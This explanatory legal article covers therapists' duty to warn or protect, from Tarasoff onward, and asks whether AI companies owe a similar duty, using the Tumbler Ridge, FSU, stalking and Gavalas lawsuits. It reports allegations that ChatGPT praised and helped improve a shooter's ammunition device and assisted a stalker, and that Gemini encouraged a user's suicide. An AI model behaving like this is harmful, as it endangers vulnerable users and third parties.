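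In June 2001 Geno Colello told his father that he wanted to die and was thinking of harming Keith Ewing, who had begun dating Colello's former partner. The father told Colello's therapist, David Goldstein. Colello entered a hospital, came out soon afterward, and killed Ewing and himself. The trial court ruled for Goldstein because he had heard about the threat from the father and not from the patient. The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), holding that a threat counts as the patient's own communication if a close relative passes it on to help with the patient's treatment.

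The *Ewing* court also read the statute as requiring a warning, so a therapist who had protected the victim in some other way could still be liable. Weinstock and colleagues describe a patient who said when she was admitted to a hospital that she wanted to kill her father. He was about to leave prison after serving a sentence for killing her mother, and he had recently threatened the patient too. A day later she had calmed down, and her doctors believed he was much more likely to kill her than she was to kill him. Under *Ewing*, they risked liability if they didn't warn him. Weinstock isn't neutral, because he helped get the law changed, but the example is hard to rebut.

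The legislature changed the statute in 2006 so that a warning was no longer required but still gave the therapist immunity. An earlier draft from the California Legislature (2005) would also have required the threat to come from the patient "himself or herself". The version that passed left this out, so *Ewing*'s rule about relatives remained in force. An amendment that took effect in 2013 removed the word "warn" from the name of the duty, but according to the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012), the legislature intended no change of substance. A California therapist can therefore warn and be immune, or do something else and defend it as reasonable.

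Washington's supreme court reached the opposite conclusion in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). Jan DeMeerleer had been a psychiatrist's outpatient for about nine years and had sometimes talked of suicide and of killing people. He killed his former fiancée and one of her sons, then himself. He had never told the psychiatrist that he meant to hurt either victim. The court nevertheless held that the psychiatrist had a duty to protect anyone the patient foreseeably endangered, and left it to a jury to decide whether these victims were foreseeable.

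If Dale were seeing a therapist in California, Boyd's family would have to show that the remark about the bar was a serious threat. In Washington, they could also rely on the weeks of sleeplessness and resentment, and argue that a competent professional would have foreseen the danger.

### The state count

According to the most recent count, in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), 29 states impose a mandatory duty to warn or protect. Another 17 allow a therapist to disclose a threat without breaching confidentiality but don't require it. The remaining four have neither rule.

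Other counts differ. A table in *The Tarasoff Rule* puts 34 states in the mandatory group, 11 of them because of court decisions alone. It lists ten states and the District of Columbia as permissive, and six as having no guidance. Some of the disagreement is probably over states whose courts have hinted at a duty but not yet imposed one. The law confuses therapists too. In a survey by Pabian and colleagues, 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's rule.

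Courts rarely hold therapists liable. Soulier, Maislen and Beck (2010), in *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, reviewed 70 cases from 1985 to 2006. Clinicians won 46, plaintiffs won six, and most of the others went back to trial courts. These figures exclude settlements, so therapists may have paid more often than they lost in court. In January 2025, a Connecticut court declined to extend a psychiatric facility's duty of care to a patient's victim. PLUS's *Tarasoff, Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder, and the Duty to Warn* (2026) compares that case to *Tarasoff*.

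### When the patient is the one in danger

In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), California's Court of Appeal refused to extend *Tarasoff* to require therapists to warn a patient's family about a risk of suicide. Tammy Bellah had died of an overdose while she was a psychiatrist's patient. Her parents sued him, alleging that he had known she was suicidal and had neither told them nor taken steps to prevent her death. The court reasoned that a duty to reveal a patient's suicidal thoughts could interfere with treatment. But it accepted that a psychiatrist owes a suicidal patient reasonable care, and that failing to provide it can be malpractice. The parents lost because they had sued too late.

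A therapist owes the patient a duty of careful treatment, which she can meet in many ways. She might see Dale more often, get him to hand over a gun, or arrange a hospital stay. Telling a relative is sometimes the best step, but the relative may be the reason he wants to die. If she decides that calling his family would only drive him out of treatment, and competent colleagues would find that reasonable, she hasn't breached her duty by keeping quiet. Boyd's position is different because, unlike Dale, he may not know that he is in danger.

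Suicide also raises a problem of causation. Courts traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which broke the link between anyone else's carelessness and the death. *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) reports that about half the states keep that rule. The others have made exceptions for psychiatrists or for all doctors, or have dropped the rule. Dillbary and colleagues found signs that expanding psychiatrists' liability may do harm, and they suggest keeping or reviving the old rule for mental health specialists.

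### Whether these laws save lives

Clark's prediction went untested for decades, until the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across states as they adopted their laws at different times. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), he concluded that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raise the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%, which would mean 20 more killings a year in a state of five million.

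An earlier version, in Edwards's *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), sets out the method in detail. It covers 1981 to 2003 and uses death certificates to count homicides. In simplified form the model is

ln(h) = αm + βd + γX + s + y + e

Here h is a state's homicide rate in a given year. The variable m is 1 if the state had a mandatory law that year and 0 otherwise, and d is defined the same way for permissive laws. X stands for controls such as unemployment, police spending, cocaine use, suicide rates and other crime. The terms s and y account for lasting differences between states and changes that affected the whole country, and e is the unexplained remainder. The main specification also allows each state its own time trend. The key coefficient, α, is roughly the proportional change in homicides after a state adopts a mandatory law.

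Edwards estimated α at 0.058 when counting a law from the year it passed, and at 0.045 when counting from its first full year. Killings by people the victim knew rose by more, about 10% to 13%. This fits the theory, because the duty mostly concerns victims whom a therapist could identify. Edwards also ran the model on car theft, larceny and robbery, which the laws shouldn't affect. Only three of 30 estimates were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce.

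The result still deserves a good deal of doubt:

- The margin of error is wide. Taken with its standard error, the first estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 12%.
- The effect looks too big. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean half as many extra killings as all such people commit. People who avoided treatment because of the law could account for some of these, but that is a lot of people to scare away.
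- Many of the laws passed between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, when crack cocaine was driving homicide up in some states much more than in others. Edwards controls for this with cocaine arrests and drug deaths, which are crude measures.
- Economists have since shown that models of this kind can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes as the years pass, because early adopters end up serving as the comparison for later ones.
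- One check is hard to assess. Edwards expected no effect on manslaughter, which is not premeditated, but in the 2011 version one of the two tables of manslaughter results repeats nearly all the figures from the main homicide table. This looks like a copying error.

California adopted its duty before the study's data begin, so it does not affect the estimate for mandatory laws. The study also has no data on whether people avoided therapy or hid violent thoughts, which is how the laws are thought to cause harm.

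Edwards recommends that states switch to a permissive rule or have no rule. The figures support this less well than they seem to, because the 2011 estimate for permissive laws, though close to zero, is so imprecise that their true effect could be as large as that of mandatory laws.

Surveys of therapists give some support to the mechanism. In the studies Edwards summarizes, Wise found that a quarter of therapists thought patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence after *Tarasoff*. Rosenhan and colleagues later found that 60% saw at least somewhat more reluctance to discuss sensitive information. Givelber and colleagues found that psychologists had become 30% more likely to commit patients to a hospital against their will. But Edwards points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule that exposed them to lawsuits.

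How a therapist gives the warning may matter as much as the legal duty. Therapists in one study reported that warning others helped their relationship with the patient or left it unchanged if they had talked to the patient first, but damaged it if they had not.

The evidence does not support the belief that mandatory laws save lives, and it gives some reason to fear that they lead to more deaths. But it is much too weak to establish that they cause one homicide in twenty.

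### What triggers the duty

The details vary by state, but the same conditions recur. They can be applied to anyone, including a friend, a pastor or, as in some recent lawsuits, an AI company.

1. The defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. Treating someone as a patient is enough, but friendship isn't. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's supreme court declined to put church counselors under a similar duty to prevent a suicide.
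2. The defendant knows about the danger. In California the patient, or a close relative helping with his treatment, must have communicated a threat. Under the 1976 ruling, it was enough that a competent professional would have recognized the danger.
3. The threat is serious. Many states also require that the violence be imminent. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder may say that he can't stop imagining stabbing his wife, but PLUS notes that such thoughts horrify the people who have them and usually signal distress, not intent.
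4. Someone could identify the victim. The patient doesn't have to give a name if a moment's thought would supply it, as it would for Boyd. A threat against some child in the neighborhood isn't specific enough in California, while Washington asks only whether the victim was foreseeable.
5. The defendant can take a reasonable step that would make the victim safer. Courts usually treat this as part of reasonable care and not as a separate test. Calling the police is the obvious step, though it didn't save Tatiana Tarasoff. In a survey of officers in Michigan and North Carolina in 1998 and 1999, only 3% knew of the *Tarasoff* ruling, and 24% said that their station had a policy on warning the potential victims of violent patients.

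## The view that AI companies should have a duty to warn or protect

Dale has no therapist, so the only people who could warn Curtis Boyd work for the company that runs the assistant. Some legal scholars think the law should require such warnings, and dozens of plaintiffs are asking a federal court in California to agree. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided the question.

### Lior's argument, and Calo's

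Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, notes that AI companies already look for dangerous conversations, using automated systems to flag worrying messages, some of which employees read. Lior argues that a company may then have the same kind of special knowledge as the therapist in *Tarasoff*, and that the law could reasonably expect it to act.

Lior adds that AI companies can disclose a threat more easily than therapists can. A therapist who warns a victim breaks the confidentiality that therapy depends on, while AI companies promise their users much less, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Lior thinks this may be a rare case in which weak privacy protection serves public safety. This is the shakiest part of her argument because it holds only while that protection stays weak. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and if lawmakers decide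 to protect those conversations, a duty to disclose them will become as awkward for companies as it is for therapists.

Her last reason, which will appeal mainly to lawyers, is that a negligence suit over a failure to warn would be simpler to try than a product liability suit. A family that sues under product liability may have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product and why a model that nobody fully understands behaved as it did. In a negligence suit, a jury would consider more familiar matters, such as what the employees knew and what they did next. But the family would first have to establish that there was a duty to warn, and courts may find that question just as hard as deciding what counts as a product.

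Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, recommends a narrow duty that would arise only after an AI system had flagged a user's behavior and people had reviewed it. She admits that this duty could tempt companies to monitor less, but she expects courts to reject willful blindness. However, a court that held a company liable for what it chose not to see would have gone beyond the narrow duty. A federal law may offer a better answer to the concern about monitoring. It requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to search for it, and many large companies search anyway. But ignoring such material would ruin a company's reputation, which might not be true of ignoring angry users.

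Ryan Calo's argument began as a response to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had noted that the law protects what people tell their therapists and suggested that it might similarly protect conversations with AI tools. According to Tech Policy Lab, Calo answered that this protection would not necessarily hold when somebody is about to get hurt. This is a fair reply, because a company that wants the therapist's privilege can hardly refuse the duty to warn that comes with it. Calo's test fits Dale's case badly. Lior's test, unlike his, depends on what the company knows, so her duty could apply if a reviewer read Dale's message about the bar and took it seriously.

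### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, for conversations involving gun violence. Employees reviewed the account and the company closed it, but nobody told the police. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that two reviewers believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. Both accounts could be true, since the reviewers may have thought her dangerous without seeing any sign that she was about to act.

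On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

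O'Leary wrote in her February 26 letter that OpenAI had started refining its criteria for police referrals several months earlier, and that under the new criteria it would report the account it had closed in June. If those criteria were in force before the shooting, the company had a rule that would have led it to report Van Rootselaar but did not apply it to accounts it had already closed. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said OpenAI would review old cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this.

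Mediation failed. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026), and 30 more plaintiffs sued in early September. By November there were 41 suits, from victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district. OpenAI first tried to have the cases heard in British Columbia, arguing that they involved the province's policing, mental health treatment and firearms rules (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little.

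Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in October that ChatGPT had acted like a therapist to Van Rootselaar and that OpenAI therefore had a responsibility similar to a psychotherapist's. On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss every suit. They said that they had no duty to warn the police, that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

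The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, does not appear to have ruled on that motion. On December 3 she decided a smaller dispute, ordering the release of most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. She found that OpenAI had given no compelling reason to keep them sealed, especially as the press had already published many of them. Passages about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. That finding could affect any duty to warn, because the act's emergency exception lets a company give the contents of messages to the government but does not cover giving them to the intended victim.

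### How a California court would decide

If California law governs, the judge must follow two decisions of the state's supreme court. In *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), a UCLA student stabbed a classmate in a chemistry lab after the university learned that he was hearing voices. The court held that universities have a special relationship with their students and must take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence in class. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three athletes sued over a coach who sexually abused them when they were teenagers. The court let their claims proceed against the sport's national governing body, which could control the coach, but not against the US Olympic Committee.

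*Brown* also settled the order in which courts analyze a duty to protect. A plaintiff must first show a special relationship or another recognized source of a duty to act. The court then weighs the policy factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), which can limit or remove the duty but cannot create it. This order weakens Lior's argument, because most of what she writes about warning signs and the ease of disclosure belongs to the second step.

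OpenAI had no dealings with the victims at Tumbler Ridge, so the plaintiffs need to show a special relationship between the company and the shooter. According to *Regents*, one party to such a relationship typically depends on the other, who has some control over that person's welfare and often benefits from the arrangement. The relationship has boundaries, so the duty does not extend to the public at large. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT night after night may well depend on it. OpenAI earns money from the service, controls the replies and can close the account, but it cannot send anyone to a hospital, as a therapist can at least try to do.

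Setting boundaries is harder for the plaintiffs. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and a relationship it has with all of them is not special in any useful sense. Lior's narrow duty would help by singling out the few accounts that employees have reviewed.

OpenAI also has a useful precedent in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). A man died after using a social website to find heroin that turned out to contain fentanyl. The federal appeals court that covers California found that the site had no special relationship with its users. Unlike ChatGPT, which writes its own messages, the site carried messages written by other users.

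The plaintiffs may not need a special relationship if ChatGPT's replies made the shooting more likely, because the ordinary duty of care would then apply. Judge Corley called ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health "a central issue". According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on how to improve it. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs could challenge what ChatGPT told her as well as OpenAI's failure to act. This is probably their strongest argument, though they would still have to prove that the replies helped cause the deaths.

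At the second step, a judge would weigh the *Rowland* factors roughly as follows:

- How foreseeable the harm was. This favors the plaintiffs when employees have read the messages, and much less when nobody has.
- How certain it is that the plaintiffs suffered injury. That is obvious here.
- How closely the company's conduct is connected to the injury. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and the police might have done no more than the officers who let Prosenjit Poddar go.
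- How much moral blame the company deserves. It deserves a lot if managers overruled employees who wanted to call the police.
- Whether a duty would prevent future harm. The homicide studies of therapists' duties give no reason to assume so.
- How heavy the burden would be on the company and the community. Large companies can afford more reviewers, but false alarms and surveillance would burden their users.
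- Whether insurance is available, and at what cost. Insurers have little experience with this risk.

Courts apply these factors to whole categories of cases, so OpenAI's conduct in June 2025 would matter less than what AI companies can generally foresee and how much a duty would burden them. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's supreme court refused to make employers liable to the families of workers who brought Covid home. The harm was foreseeable, but the court thought the burden would be too great. A duty to watch every conversation would probably fail for the same reason, but a duty limited to threats that the company's employees have read has a much better chance.

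Plaintiffs who can't show a special relationship could use the rule about people who undertake to help, because OpenAI did set up a system to find dangerous users and report some of them. But they would normally have to show that carelessness in the undertaking increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge seems to have known about OpenAI's reviewers, and it is hard to argue that closing the account made the town less safe than leaving the account open would have. The rule would work better against a company that promises to alert a user's family. If a father stops checking on his son because the company has promised to tell him about a crisis, and a careless error stops the alert, he can say that he relied on the promise. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason not to offer such alerts.

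OpenAI's lack of a license helps it only in part. It can fairly cite *Nally*, the case about church counselors, but the California statute that narrowed the duty in 1985 protects only psychotherapists. If a court imposed a duty on an AI company, the company could not rely on that statute, and its duty might be broader than a therapist's.

### Three other suits

The conditions that trigger a therapist's duty produce different results in three other cases.

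| Suit | Who was in danger | What the company knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking suit against OpenAI | The woman who sued | She had complained to it | Cut off the user |
| Florida State University suit against OpenAI | People on a campus | OpenAI says it could not have known of the plan | Call the police, if it had recognized the danger |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | The user himself | Its systems had allegedly flagged him 38 times | Restrict the account or get him help |

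The woman in the April 2026 stalking suit has the strongest case that OpenAI knew who the victim was, because she had contacted the company herself. A duty to warn would not help her, since she already knew about the danger. She needs a duty to protect, which could have required OpenAI to close the man's account or at least to stop ChatGPT from helping him. She also needs a special relationship or another source of duty, and a complaint alone probably doesn't create one. It would help her if an employee had promised to act. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court let a woman pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise to remove fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted.

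The Florida State suit has the weakest failure-to-warn claim of the three. A gunman killed two people at the university in April 2025, allegedly after long conversations with ChatGPT about how to use his weapon most effectively. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Many people ask about guns, and many states would not treat a campus full of students as an identifiable victim. A Florida appeals court also refused to adopt *Tarasoff* for a psychiatrist's outpatient in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). The plaintiff would have a stronger claim based on what ChatGPT told the gunman.

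Jonathan Gavalas, of Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. In a legal complaint, his father alleges that Gavalas had a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini, and that Gemini encouraged him to kill himself so that the two could be together. He also alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, and that Google never restricted it, even after Gavalas uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying.

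Lior thinks this could support a duty to protect him by restricting the account or alerting the authorities, and suggests that even adult users might have to name an emergency contact. But her narrow duty requires human review as well as a flag, and her account of the complaint doesn't show that anyone at Google read the conversations. *Bellah* is also an obstacle to any duty to alert his family. The father's better argument is that Google owed his son careful treatment as a user, and that a careful company would have stopped the conversations.

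### What companies now report

In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that human reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police. To respect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases, but was exploring a way for users to choose a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could reach in a crisis. The next month it introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. These differences roughly match the law on therapists, which allows more disclosure when the patient threatens someone else.

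According to O'Leary, OpenAI's newer criteria account for users who may not mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Experts on mental health and behavior now help assess difficult cases. The company also promised Canada direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence. This policy is broader than California's rule for therapists, which covers only threats against an identifiable victim, but it is also narrower in that OpenAI still looks for a risk of imminent violence, while the California statute doesn't mention imminence.

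A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and outsiders can't easily tell how well the policy works. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, concludes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should disclose more about their practices rather than report more users to the police.

### Canada's bill

Canadian ministers at first seemed ready to go further. After they summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa in February 2026, Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes if the company did not do so very quickly, The Logic reported. Under Bill C-34, which the government introduced on June 10, operators would have to publish safety plans that describe any protocols they have for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they use them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. But the bill does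 not require companies to report dangerous users to the police.

The bill does impose a duty to act within the conversation. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, the service must immediately interrupt and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. The same rule applies to suicide and self-harm. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. Regulators could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

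This would protect potential victims only if the dangerous person accepts help. Van Rootselaar opened a new account after OpenAI banned her, so a message with a phone number might not have stopped her. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, points out that restricting access to chatbots does not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behavior. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill had not become law in October 2026, when the government tabled a statement on its implications for Charter rights, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

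### Whether the developer or the deployer would have the duty

OpenAI and Google both train their models and offer them to the public, so the courts in these suits don't have to separate the roles of developer and deployer. When a wellness app uses another company's model, the app's operator is the deployer and has the relationship with the user. It probably knows her email address and perhaps her name, and it can close her account. The developer may scan the same messages for misuse but often knows only which business sent them, so it could learn that someone is planning a murder without being able to tell the police who that person is.

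A duty to warn should therefore fall mainly on the deployer, and a developer that spots a threat should have to pass it on. Canada's bill puts its duties on operators, though who controls a chatbot "depends on how the service is built", according to the headline of Law360 Canada's *Who controls the chatbot?*. A small deployer with nobody to read flagged conversations at night could pay the developer or a specialist firm to do so, but the deployer should still be liable if it ignores a threat that a reviewer reports.

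## What the law asks of coaches, peer supporters and clergy

OpenAI has told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a licensed psychotherapist. Life coaches, peer supporters, crisis-line volunteers and pastors are not licensed psychotherapists either, and they lawfully counsel people in distress. They are a closer comparison than the psychologist in *Tarasoff* for an assistant that claims no credentials, and the law requires much less of them.

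### Coaches

No American state appears to license life coaches, and anyone may use the title. Utah has come closest to changing this. According to KSL NewsRadio, its first bill on the subject came after Jodi Hildebrandt, a therapist turned life coach, was convicted of child abuse. A former client told ProPublica that Hildebrandt had been glad to escape the rules for therapists because she now had "free rein to actually change peoples' lives".

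A 2024 Utah bill would have made coaches register with the state. Legislators sent it back for study, and the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review (2024) surveyed the state's therapists and looked at who was working there as a coach. The office found that licensing would be difficult because coaches offer varied services under vague titles, ProPublica reported. The same objection applies more strongly to a general-purpose AI assistant, because it also does tasks unrelated to counseling, such as fixing spreadsheets.

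Instead of licensing coaches, Utah passed a law in March 2025 that lets only licensed therapists present themselves as having the skills and training to address mental illness and "emotional disorders". Even before that, coaches could not practice therapy. State investigators usually asked dissatisfied clients whether the coach had diagnosed them, created a treatment plan, or treated them for a disorder such as depression, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2024). If the client answered no to all three questions, the state could do nothing. Dale would have to answer no to all three about his assistant.

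Utah has not enforced this line very actively. The Tribune counted 25 people the state had cited in a decade for unauthorized practice in the mental health field. Complaints that lead to no discipline stay secret, so a client can't find out what earlier clients said in them about a coach. The 2025 bill created an enforcement fund, as Deseret News (2025) reported, but ProPublica found that the law provided no money for more investigators. ProPublica also found that about a third of 43 therapists who no longer had a license were apparently still working in the field.

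Regulators elsewhere have also acted against coaches who did work that requires a professional license. Florida fined a health coach, Heather Del Castillo, for selling diet advice without a dietitian's license, and a federal appeals court rejected her free-speech challenge in 2022.

Some coaches accept stricter rules voluntarily. The International Coaching Federation (ICF), a professional association, has a code of ethics that binds only its members and credential holders. The heaviest penalty, according to the ICF's *Expectations of ICF Coaches*, is the loss of that membership or credential, so an expelled coach can keep coaching.

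The International Coaching Federation's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025) explains that the code requires coaches to keep what they hear confidential, but also to agree with the client beforehand on what they may have to disclose, including a likely danger to the client or to others. Coaches have no privilege in court, so a judge can order them to reveal what a client said. They must also stay within their competence and watch for signs that a client needs someone else. A coach who thinks therapy or another service would suit a client better should discuss it with the client, but the client decides.

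Two of the rules for coaches would be hard for an AI company to follow. A coach who thinks a client is no longer benefiting should say so, withdraw and encourage the client to look for other support, but few companies would do this with a paying subscriber. Coaches also may not have romantic relationships with clients, but some companies sell companion chatbots for that purpose.

Britain restricts counselling less than most American states do. Anyone there may work as a "counsellor" or "psychotherapist", since the law protects neither title, though it does protect some related ones, such as "clinical psychologist" and "art therapist". Many counsellors join a voluntary register, and a public body accredits the better registers, but a counsellor who is removed from one can keep her job title. A company that called its chatbot a counsellor would therefore break no title law in Britain, though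 it would in Nevada. British counsellors still owe their clients reasonable care, and a client harmed by a counsellor's carelessness can sue whether or not the title is protected.

### Peer supporters

Peer supporters have had a mental illness or addiction, or have cared for a relative who has, and they help others in a similar situation. Their work is nonclinical. They share their experience, help people set goals and put them in touch with services. Forty-nine states have a certification program. *National Model Standards for Peer Support Certification* (Awadalla, 2023) sets out recommendations for these programs on behalf of SAMHSA, the federal agency for mental health and addiction services. SAMHSA updated the recommendations in 2026.

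SAMHSA recommends 40 to 60 hours of training for peer supporters. State requirements ranged from under 25 hours to 480, and most were between 40 and 46. Of 55 state certifications, 22 also required supervised work experience, in some cases 2,000 hours. SAMHSA would cap supervised work at 120 hours and drop requirements for formal education, because it worries that high barriers keep good people out. It wants applicants to sign a code of ethics that covers confidentiality, personal boundaries and mandated reporting, and a committee of certified peers to review breaches.

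The essential qualification for a peer supporter is lived experience, which applicants have to describe for themselves. No chatbot can have it. If one told Dale it knew how it felt to be fired, it would be deceiving him about what makes peer support valuable.

Certification isn't a license, and people can do peer work without it. Many get certified because it helps them find a paid job and lets their employer bill Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions on Medicaid and CHIP Coverage of Peer Support Services* (2024) lists the conditions. The state has to define the training and certification, a supervisor has to oversee the peer, and the support has to be part of an individual care plan with measurable goals. States may let a more experienced peer, rather than a clinician, be the supervisor.

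Medicaid can impose these conditions because it pays the bill. An insurer could do the same to a company seeking reimbursement for its mental health app. But only Dale pays for his assistant, and he lacks the leverage to demand that someone supervise it.

SAMHSA's standards include suicide prevention and crisis response among the subjects that peers should study, but don't specify what a peer must do when someone is suicidal. That depends on the state's code of ethics and the employer's protocol. Typically the peer tells a supervisor and stays with the person until a clinician or crisis team takes over. A few dozen hours of training may be enough for this job partly because the peer can hand the person over to someone with more training, whereas an AI assistant that can only provide a phone number can't ensure that the user calls it.

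### Crisis lines

Many crisis lines rely on volunteers, who need no license but work under trained supervisors. In the United States, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline connects callers to local centers, which must follow the network's rules to belong to it. Counselors ask about suicide directly. If the danger seems imminent, they first try to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe, such as giving a gun to a neighbor or having a relative come over. If the caller won't or can't cooperate, the rules require the counselor to send emergency help without consent.

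Lifeline counselors rarely send help without the caller's cooperation. The Lifeline says that fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services. Sending help this way is much more common when callers are at imminent risk. Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied 491 such calls in 2016 and found that counselors had done so in about a quarter of them.

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a crisis line, generally respects callers' decisions to refuse help if they are still able to make them. Trans Lifeline, an American service, doesn't call the police or an ambulance unless the caller agrees. It reasons that a police visit can itself be dangerous, and that people who fear one won't call or won't be honest. Justice Clark had much the same worry about therapists in 1976.

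Crisis lines show that a helper's duties don't have to come from a license or a court. The 988 network requires its volunteers to take steps, which can end in sending the police, that the law doesn't require of a pastor or a friend, and it enforces this through membership. It can require this because the service exists for suicidal people and a counselor has usually talked to the caller for some time before deciding. Neither is true of a general assistant, so a company that copied only the last step would be copying the riskiest part.

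### Nally v. Grace Community Church

The leading case on unlicensed counselors is the Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally belonged to a Protestant church of more than 10,000 people in Los Angeles County and talked to several of its pastors about his depression. On March 11, 1979, he took an overdose of an antidepressant. In the hospital he told two of the pastors he was sorry he had not died. The pastors told nobody, assuming that the staff knew about his state of mind.

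A psychiatrist recommended that Nally enter a psychiatric hospital, but Nally and his father were reluctant, and Nally went to stay with the senior pastor, John MacArthur. MacArthur encouraged him to keep his psychiatric appointments and sent him to a doctor, also a deacon, who recommended a psychiatric hospital too. The psychiatrist offered to have Nally committed, but his mother said, "He's not crazy," and his parents refused.

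Eleven days before his death, Nally asked another pastor, Rich Thomson, whether Christians who kill themselves are still saved. Thomson said that a person once saved is always saved, but that it would be wrong to think in such terms. He arranged a physical examination, and when Nally later brought up seeing a psychologist, Thomson suggested one. Nally shot himself on April 1, at age 24.

His parents sued the church and four pastors. The trial judge dismissed the case after hearing the parents' evidence. An appeals court revived it, holding that all "nontherapist counselors", religious or secular, must refer suicidal people to professionals who can help them. The supreme court reversed that decision. Five of the seven justices found no duty, and similar suits in other states had rarely succeeded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Reject ‘Clergy Malpractice’ Claim in Suicide*.

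Chief Justice Lucas, writing for the majority, first considered whether the pastors had a special relationship with Nally that gave them a duty to prevent his suicide. California courts had found such a duty when a hospital had the patient in its care, and had recognized that a psychiatrist could commit malpractice in treating a suicidal outpatient. The pastors were not treating Nally medically and had no control over his surroundings, and knowing that he might kill himself was not enough to create a duty.

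The majority then considered the policy factors from *Rowland*. The link between the pastors' conduct and the death was weak, because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks. A duty to refer might stifle free and religious counseling and scare away people who feared a counselor would have them committed. The legislature had exempted clergy from licensing and protected many volunteers from negligence suits. Lucas thought extending liability to "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships" would go against that policy. He also doubted that courts could write one standard of care for every denomination, or that the Constitution would let them.

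In a footnote, however, the majority left open whether unlicensed counselors could be liable if they "hold themselves out as professionals". Justice Kaufman, joined by Justice Broussard, thought these pastors had done so. The church's counselors saw large numbers of outsiders, and a secretary booked their appointments. Thomson had written a guide that listed suicide, deep depression and schizophrenia among the problems a biblical counselor could handle. Several counselors testified they were competent to treat such conditions.

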